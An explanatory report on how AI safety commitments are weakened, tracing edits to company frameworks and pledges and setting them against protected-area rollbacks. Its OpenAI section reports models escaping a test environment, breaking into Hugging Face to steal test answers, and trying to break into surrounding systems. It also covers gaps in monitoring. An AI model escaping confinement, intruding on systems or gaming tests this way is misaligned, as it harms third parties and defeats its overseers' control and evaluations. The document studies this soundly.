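# How AI safety commitments are weakened, and how the changes could be tracked

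## What safety commitments are and what counts as weakening one

An AI safety commitment is a published statement by which a company or government binds itself to a practice meant to limit harm from AI. Examples include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft, reporting accidents, and holding back a model that its developer cannot make safe. Some commitments use the word "must", while others use only "may". Companies began publishing them in large numbers in 2023, and governments wrote some of them into law. Both have since loosened, postponed or dropped many of them. Weakening a commitment means changing it so that it requires less of the issuer. How much the change matters depends partly on the commitment's original legal force.

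### Kinds of commitment, by legal force

A company's own policy is the least binding kind of commitment, because the company can rewrite it. The most comprehensive of these policies are safety frameworks, which are standing documents on catastrophic risk such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework. At the time, nine of the twelve frameworks gave conditions under which the company would halt a deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Cohere's gave neither. The wording also varied. Meta wrote that if a model reached its critical risk threshold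 and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development", while xAI listed thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

Joint pledges bring in a government, which publishes the text and the names of the signatories but attaches no penalty. In July 2023 seven American companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to eight pledges brokered by the Biden administration. Under the terms in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they would:

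- have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find faults, a practice known as red-teaming;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- help users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- pursue research on harms to society;
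- build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

Two clauses limited the pledges. The companies intended them to last only until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. And where a pledge mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. The wording leaves open whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of each release. If it means the date of each release, a company whose models were always slightly behind the leader's would have very few obligations under those pledges. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted that some pledges called for outside oversight, but nobody had settled who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration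 Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced eight more signatories that September.

The pledge Britain and South Korea obtained at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 focused on severe risks and required more of companies. Sixteen companies signed, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, which AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, holds as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and say what it would do if it reached one. "In the extreme",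 a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. The signatories could change their approach if they told the public and gave reasons.

Several laws now require companies to follow their own safety policies. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law lists ten subjects the framework must address, from thresholds to cybersecurity, but leaves the substance of each to the company. Developers are therefore legally bound by commitments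 they chose themselves, for as long as those commitments remain in their frameworks. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and from 1 January 2027 it will require large developers to implement, publish and adhere to their frameworks, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California in Regulating Development of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In Europe, developers can sign a Code of Practice that accompanies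 the EU's AI Act. One measure quoted by METR requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. If a model reaches the highest tier, its developer must therefore define a new one.

A company cannot edit rules that a government sets itself, by statute or executive order. SB 53 contains some of these alongside the duty to publish a framework. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, a lower threshold than the 10^26 in SB 53 and in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (DLA Piper, 2025). These rules can still be undone. A president can cancel a predecessor's order without a vote in Congress, and Order 14110 is no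 longer in force. Repealing a statute requires a legislature, but another level of government may challenge it. An order that President Trump signed in December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### The if-then form

Many of these commitments are conditional. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described the general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. Karnofsky's main example is a model whose advice could give a malicious novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may release such a model only in ways that defeat a determined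 attempt to extract the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. If it can do neither, it should not deploy or even keep the model, which in practice means pausing work when the warning signs appear.

Such a commitment appeals partly because people can accept it even if they disagree about when the capability will arrive. People who expect it soon can expect the safeguards soon too, while anyone who thinks it is remote is agreeing to little more than a programme of tests.

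Developers can't easily tell when a model has reached the threshold. A direct experiment would give amateurs laboratory equipment and an AI adviser, then see whether they built a weapon more often than a control group, but nobody could responsibly run it. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as biology questions. Failing these suggests that a model is well short of the threshold, but passing is much weaker evidence that it has reached the threshold, because the real task is harder. A model may also have memorised the answers, or may perform better with more skilful prompting. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, in which the developer acts when tests suggest that the capability is near rather than waiting for proof that the model has it.

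### Three ways to cut back a protection

Conservation researchers have classified rollbacks for longer than anyone in AI. Protected areas are a useful comparison because records of legal changes to them go back to 1892, a public database collects the cases, and researchers have studied statistically which areas governments are more likely to cut. The term for these changes, PADDD, comes from *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement (PADDD) and its conservation implications* (Mascia and Pailler, 2010). The paper's 89 historical cases from 27 countries are evidence against the common assumption that national parks are permanent.

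*Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement as a threat* (Qin, Golden Kroner and colleagues, 2019) uses the history of well-known parks to illustrate the three kinds of legal change that PADDD covers. Downgrading relaxes the limits on what people may do inside an area, how much of it they may do or where they may do it, as Congress did to Yosemite in 1892 by allowing wagon roads. Downsizing removes land or sea from the area by legally changing its boundary. Yosemite lost about a third of its original land this way in 1905 and 1906, to forestry and mining. Degazettement ends the legal protection of the whole area.

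All three have counterparts in AI. Suppose a company has promised not to deploy any model able to guide a novice to a chemical or biological weapon until outside testers have tried and failed to extract that guidance. If the company replaces "will not deploy" with "will consider delaying", or lets its own staff do the testing, it has relaxed the duty, which corresponds to a downgrade. If it keeps the duty as strict as before but confines it to biological weapons, or to models on public sale, it has narrowed the commitment, which corresponds to downsizing. Raising the capability threshold also narrows the commitment, because fewer models have to meet the same safeguards, although it can look like a technical adjustment. Deleting the promise is withdrawal, the equivalent of degazettement.

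The conservationists have had to write detailed rules for borderline cases, and the PADDDtracker database publishes them. If a government abolishes a park and immediately re-establishes it with fewer restrictions, the change may count as a downgrade. By the same logic, a company that retires its policy and issues a weaker one the same day has relaxed a commitment rather than withdrawn it.

Another PADDDtracker rule works badly for company commitments. PADDDtracker does not record a downgrade merely because a new management plan omits a ban that the old one contained; it requires an explicit statement that the law now allows more. That is sensible for a park, because the law above the management plan may still contain the ban. Most company commitments have no such law above them, so when a sentence is removed from a safety framework, the duty usually disappears too, whether or not the company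 mentions the change.

### Changing a rule and failing to apply it

PADDD covers changes in the law (de jure). *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues, 2019) separates these from how well an area is managed in practice (de facto), while allowing that the two may be related. The database's rules, set out in *PADDDtracker.org Technical Guide* (Mascia, Pailler and Krithivasan, 2012), leave out poor management and illegal activity. An official permit to quarry in a park where the law forbids it counts as a downgrade, but an increase in illegal quarrying does not. A new law that opens a park to mining counts from the day it is enacted, even if no mine follows. Conservationists call an area with legal status but no effective funding or enforcement a "paper park". *Improving the role of global conservation treaties in addressing contemporary threats*,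 an article on the protection of lions, treats paper parks and PADDD as separate problems.

The same distinction applies to AI commitments. A company that publishes a looser policy has changed the rule on that date, even if it has no model yet that benefits, while a company that skips a test its policy requires has broken a rule that still stands. The Seoul pledge provides an example of a broken rule. In late 2025, well after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed four of the original sixteen signatories, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, as having published no safety framework, though nobody had amended the pledge to excuse them.

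Some conduct is neither a change to a rule nor a breach of it, because the rule allowed it from the start. Bolivia permits extraction in certain protected areas when it creates them, so a later oil permit there is not PADDD, as Golden Kroner and colleagues explain. Google DeepMind's framework, in the version that Karnofsky quoted in 2024, provided that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause "or implement additional protocols". Choosing the protocols would have complied with the framework, which did not require a pause if the company took that option.

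Two dated copies of a document can prove that a rule changed, but a breach comes to light only if someone learns what the company did. Breaches can also lead to a rule change, when years of failure to enforce a protection become an argument for removing it. Qin and colleagues report that Oman cut its Arabian Oryx Sanctuary by 90 per cent in 2007, citing the poaching that had already ravaged the herd, and that the land it released coincided with oil and gas concessions.

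### Why a revision may be justified

Many revisions tighten a commitment or only reword it, and even one that requires less may be an improvement. Of the 269 rollbacks that Golden Kroner and colleagues counted in American protected areas, 186 came from a single 2016 rule that allows Native American tribes to gather plants for traditional purposes if the ecological effect is insignificant. Few people would consider that a loss for conservation. *Representation of Ecological Systems within the Protected Areas Network*, a study of the United States, describes the option of exchanging expensive areas that protect little for better ones. PADDDtracker still records such changes and lists the reason in a separate field, with "conservation planning" among the choices. This report likewise uses "weakening" to describe the direction of a change, not its merit.

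For AI, the usual justification is that the threshold was wrong, and because the tests are crude, this will sometimes be true. A company might have tied its safeguards to a score on a biology quiz, found that harmless models now pass it, and replaced the quiz with a trial using human novices. If the trial is as likely to catch a model that could help build a weapon, the change resembles correcting a surveying error on a park map, which PADDDtracker does not count. If the new threshold instead covers only help for trained scientists, the company has narrowed the commitment, whatever it calls the edit. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which has happened, and the company proposing the correction also gains from a looser rule, so the Seoul signatories' promise to publish their reasons has some value.

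Many revisions weaken some commitments while strengthening others. In 1990 Ecuador removed 2,088 square kilometres from Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, to grant land rights to the Waorani people, and in the same decision added 2,460 elsewhere. The park grew, but the land removed from it lost the park's protection. Similarly, if a company drops a duty to pause and adds a duty to report, a reader who asks only whether the new framework is stricter overall will miss that the duty to pause is gone.

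## How companies weaken the text of their safety policies

A safety framework contains dozens of separate commitments, and a company can loosen one by changing a verb or deleting a number. Readers can see the change only by comparing the old text with the new. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces each commitment through successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. The same few kinds of edit recur across companies, and some look like routine copyediting.

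### Weaker verbs, lost numbers and shorter lists

Google DeepMind's framework relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable. In version 2.0, from February 2025, DeepMind wrote that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming". In version 3.0, from September 2025, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Zhu ranks such wording on a four-step scale, from strongest to weakest: "must" or "will", "aim to", "may", and "recommend". The change from "will" to "may" drops two steps. The new wording also doesn't specify who decides whether an update is necessary. A team could now comply without ever revisiting a safety case, which the old wording didn't allow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of twelve companies used similarly weak phrases, such as "may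 consider" or "as appropriate", for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

DeepMind's version 3.0 also removed a number from the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old threshold covered a model that had accelerated AI development, or could, with the result that progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new one covers a model that "has been used" in this way, and the comparison is with "historical rates". The "2x" was only an example, so it never committed DeepMind to act at exactly double speed, but it gave outsiders a figure to check. The removal of "can" may matter more, because a test of the model's abilities could trigger the old threshold before anyone used the model for research, whereas the new one requires the acceleration to have already happened. In its announcement, DeepMind described its capability levels as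 "sharpened".

Anthropic loosened or removed several numerical requirements in October 2024. It lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and dropped a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger threshold. On its page of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had run its latest tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the buffer. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic attributes the changes to a three-month schedule that left teams too little time to improve their tests and a science of testing too immature to support a precise buffer. Both explanations are plausible, and Anthropic volunteered the lapses, but in each case it changed the rule to match its practice.

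A legal minimum can also lead a company to weaken its policy. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve, "to align with regulatory obligations". Zhu notes that twelve months is the longest interval the EU's Code of Practice allows, so Microsoft seems to have relaxed a voluntary promise to match the law. The South Korean company Naver gave a different reason for dropping its rule that a sixfold gain in performance would prompt an early evaluation. It said that separate criteria for context, use and impact would replace a single measure of performance.

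Vaguer wording also makes a commitment harder to check. Version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", and a list of what its post-release monitoring would draw on with the phrase "post-market monitoring". A regulator can ask whether a named council met and what it decided, but can't if the framework doesn't name the body.

Zhu follows a rule of legal interpretation under which a policy guarantees every item listed after "including" but none listed after "for example". Deleting an item from a guaranteed list therefore narrows the commitment. Anthropic's weapons thresholds used to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) they cover only chemical and biological ones. Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave no reason for the change.

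### Exemptions and clauses about rivals

A company can weaken a safety policy by adding an exemption without changing the main rule. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for any model that reaches its "High" threshold. Under footnote 6, however, a model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if OpenAI derives it from one below the threshold by distillation (training a smaller model on the original's outputs), fine-tuning (training the original further for a narrower purpose) or quantisation (storing the original's weights less precisely). This is reasonable for quantised models, because compression rarely adds ability. But developers often fine-tune a model to make it better at something, so one just below the threshold might cross it. Zhu found no mention of the footnote in the twelve items of OpenAI's changelog.

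On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by changing a footnote. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of protections against misuse and theft of model weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under these protections. The standard's main text still lists "internal employees" among the potential thieves, but the footnote, which had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", now excludes all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defines these as people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, so the standard no longer covers the employees best placed to steal a model.

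Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights.

Other clauses make a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's version 2 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI listed this clause in its changelog and attached the conditions that it would announce the adjustment, judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully risen, and stay more protective than the rival. DeepMind's version 3.0 lets the company consider its marginal risk relative to competitors when it decides on deployment. Under a similar footnote in Anthropic's version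 2.2, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival was passing a threshold without them.

The argument for these clauses is that if a dangerous system is already available, a second one adds little risk, so strict safeguards on it achieve little. But each company that lowers its safeguards gives the next a reason to do the same, and Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken collectively over time. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't stop it, because a company only has to be slightly more careful than the least careful developer.

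### Replaced files and deleted pledges

By 28 March 2025, Meta had replaced version 1.1 of its framework, dated 3 February, with a different text that kept the same version number. Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the description of which models the framework covers, so it no longer covers a model that equals the current frontier without exceeding it. Like the White House pledges, the new wording favours a company that stays slightly behind the leader. Meta published no explanation. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced in this way, and most of the differences were trivial, such as corrected spelling or a repaired link.

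Withdrawn commitments are easier to spot. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. It said that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and that keeping the commitment would add "unnecessary complexity".

Google had withdrawn a much better-known pledge the month before. Its AI Principles of 2018 included a list of applications it would not pursue, among them weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. On 4 February 2025 it published new principles without the list. Google executives wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI. In the new principles, Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it does not rule out any particular use. On the same day, DeepMind issued version 2.0 of its safety framework,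 which deals with catastrophic risk and did not replace the ban on weapons work.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made its largest revision on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 replaced version 2.2. Under the old policy, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not provide at once, the company could start with interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those were not enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, "delete model weights". It would also stop training any model at least as capable as the one it could not secure, until the security standard was in place.

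This was already narrower than Anthropic's original promise. In 2023 the company committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced that commitment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of that revision.

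Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

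Anthropic does not promise to delay if a close competitor has poor safeguards, even though it considers this situation likely enough to prepare for. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies, so the two promises may rarely take effect.

The rewrite changed much else:

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall standard | Keep risks below acceptable levels | Aim for benefits that exceed costs |
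| Weights that Anthropic cannot protect | Delete them if interim measures fail | No counterpart |
| Security against state-level thieves, once AI dramatically accelerates AI research | A requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation to the industry, with security research projects as Anthropic's own plan |
| Cyberattack abilities | On a list of capabilities for further investigation | No such list |
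| Notice to the US government when a model needs more than baseline protection | Promised | No counterpart |
| Published risk assessment | Summaries when Anthropic deploys a model | A full report every three to six months, with some redactions |
| Outside review of that assessment | Expert comments on Anthropic's assessments | Public review of reports on highly capable models, if Anthropic redacts them significantly |

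The row on state-level thieves covers a requirement that Anthropic had written about itself. In version 3.0, the matching passage instead begins "A frontier developer should", and Anthropic adds that it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and more careful ones lose their influence. In its announcement, Anthropic also said it had found its thresholds ambiguous, because models now pass most of the quick biology tests while slower laboratory trials remain inconclusive. It added that governments had moved slowly and that a company might be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, describes one such safeguard, security against the most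 capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

These reasons support an exception for careless rivals, but version 2.2 already had one, in the footnote about lowering safeguards. To use it, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in urging the US government to act. The default was to pause unless the company could justify an exception. Version 3.0 reverses this for the most dangerous models, letting Anthropic proceed unless it has evidence that one of the two situations applies. It keeps some of the old conditions in a different form. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body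 it consults on policy, must approve the decision. Anthropic must also report how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

Version 3.0 strengthened the policy in other respects. The new Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and the company must explain in them why the benefits justify the risks. Staff can now report a breach of the policy to any of several recipients, whereas before they had to go to the officer in charge of the policy.

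Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". Such goals can still lead to work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company aimed to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as effectively as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, and finished in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic may revise a goal it is going to miss, and promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal because it would otherwise miss it.

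### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework as the policy that California's SB 53 obliges it to follow, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it still describes as voluntary. It issued the framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, and also uses it to address New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. SB 53 probably does not oblige Anthropic to keep a commitment that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

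Version 2.2 of Anthropic's voluntary policy planned for security audits, which the company expected to include independent checks of its risk assessments, an audit of a sample of its controls, and tests by outside experts with a strong record in the industry. Zhu found the closest remaining text in the compliance framework, where Anthropic states that its controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The new wording is vaguer but may have more legal force. Anthropic did not mention the move when it announced version 3.0, so someone comparing only the two versions of the policy would conclude that Anthropic had abandoned the audits.

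Anthropic has since revised the compliance framework three times. In March 2026 it changed the risk tiers in all four of the framework's risk categories to "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". It changed some of the tiers again in June and July. Anthropic publishes a changelog and promises to justify any material update within thirty days, much as SB 53 requires. However, the three earlier versions are no longer on the site that hosts the framework, so readers cannot check whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

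### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a beta version of its framework in December 2023 and version 2 on 15 April 2025. The beta tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act autonomously. OpenAI scored each risk low, medium, high or critical, before and after it applied safeguards. It would deploy a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing a model only if every score was high or lower.

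Version 2 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other rules, such as its terms of service, and it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics. It said it wanted to concentrate on risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Two thresholds, High and Critical, replaced the four-level scale. OpenAI may deploy a High model once its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

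Like the beta, the new deployment rule allows OpenAI to release a dangerous model if it has adequate safeguards. Under the beta, OpenAI had to show that the safeguards brought the model down to a lower level on a published scale. Now its leaders judge, with advice from an internal safety group, whether the safeguards are sufficient. Meta made a comparable change in April 2026, when its rule for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta stated the change in its changelog. It also began to require strong additional evidence that the mitigations withstand attack, and Zhu classes the edit as a weakening that contains a strengthening.

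OpenAI loosened its commitment to outside scrutiny without mentioning the change in any of the twelve items in its changelog. In the beta, it had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" so that outsiders could help test its models. Version 2 keeps only a clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI decides when to use it. Zhu counted thirty commitments in the beta that OpenAI weakened, removed or moved, two that it strengthened, and ten new ones in version 2. One improvement was a written report on each High model's safeguards, for the internal safety group to review before deployment.

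### xAI's unexplained revisions

xAI published five versions of its framework between February 2025 and June 2026, and Zhu found no explanation for any of the revisions. In August 2025 the company replaced a commitment to have outsiders red-team its safeguards with wording that no longer guarantees outside involvement.

Until June 2026, xAI's policy allowed deployment only if a model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. xAI planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. Instead, the June revision replaced the MASK threshold with acceptance criteria for each risk, "incorporating a margin of security", and gave no figures. The old threshold was lax, since a model could lie in almost half of the tests and still pass, but it was unusually precise, and outsiders could run the benchmark to check the result. The same revision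 strengthened ten other commitments and added ten new ones.

### Later revisions

Most of these policies had changed again by the autumn of 2026. DeepMind's version 3.1, from April, mostly strengthened the policy, unlike its predecessor. Zhu counted ten commitments that it strengthened, eleven that it added and six that it weakened. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, but version 2 of its existing policy was still the latest numbered edition in Zhu's collection, which runs to July.

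Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 made the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. Previously, a model had to give significant help towards a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more accurately.

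Version 3.4, from 8 July, requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a Risk Report. It also narrows access to the fully unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth.

The same version redefined the "highly capable" models that the promises of delay apply to. Under the new definition, Anthropic would not normally count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. It argued that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress does not indicate. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would still meet the definition.

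In April Anthropic had also stated explicitly that it may pause even when the policy does not require it to, and in version 3.4 it says it "would strongly consider" doing so. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. By then it was also planning a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

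## How a commitment is set aside while its text stays the same

A company can leave its safety policy unchanged and still not do what outsiders understood it to promise. It can read the wording narrowly, decide that a particular product falls outside it, miss a deadline, or never carry out the promise at all. Disputes over models from OpenAI, Google and xAI illustrate narrow readings and exemptions, and in each case the company maintained that its policy allowed what it did.

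### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. But it could not rule this out, because the model had passed all three of its warning tests, so it treated the model as High as a precaution.

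One row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) determines what the company then had to do. One column describes two risks of a High model. Attackers could use the model to automate their work, and the model itself could bypass OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring. The second risk arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The next column, which lists safeguards, requires protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", but it does not mention autonomy.

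OpenAI applied the condition in the risks column to the safeguards column as well. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these protections only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which did not operate in real time, would not have met the standard for such protections. Both sides could therefore agree on roughly what OpenAI had done, but they disagreed over whether the framework required more.

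OpenAI's reading fits the row's purpose, since the protections against misalignment address a danger that the framework describes only for autonomous models. But the critics' reading fits the wording better. A second table in the framework appears to require a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model with long-range autonomy is High in any category, so the cybersecurity row would add little if it also applied only to autonomous models.

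Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. The other evidence in the system card is mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, which OpenAI said suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and American government testers found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a test by the security firm Irregular. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy, which it was less able to measure.

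The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it was "confident in our compliance". A spokesperson said the company's internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the finding on autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

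The dispute resumed in July 2026, after two more advanced OpenAI models escaped from a test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The models reportedly worked on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*). Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of autonomy. Several experts also thought the models had reached the framework's Critical level, at which OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston conceded that the definition left room for doubt, because one of its tests requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer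 Fortune's questions about the Critical level, but promised a technical report.

OpenAI gave more detail the next month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs, and didn't cover every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI extended the monitoring and paused some training for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time and said that safeguards against misaligned actions had to cover internal development as well as release. It had delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened those safeguards. It also ran tests modelled on the July incident, without the safeguards it uses in its products. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in that incident, tried to break into surrounding systems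 in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

None of this settles what the framework required in February, because GPT-5.3-Codex was a weaker model and nobody has shown that the missing safeguards led to harm. But the danger described in the disputed row had become real within six months. A similar dispute might now have less legal weight, because in May OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate Frontier Governance Framework as its response to laws such as SB 53, and said the Preparedness Framework included practices that go beyond legal requirements.

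### Google and the updated Deep Think

Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update to a model brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". That wording became important when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3, on 12 February 2026. Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that the new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

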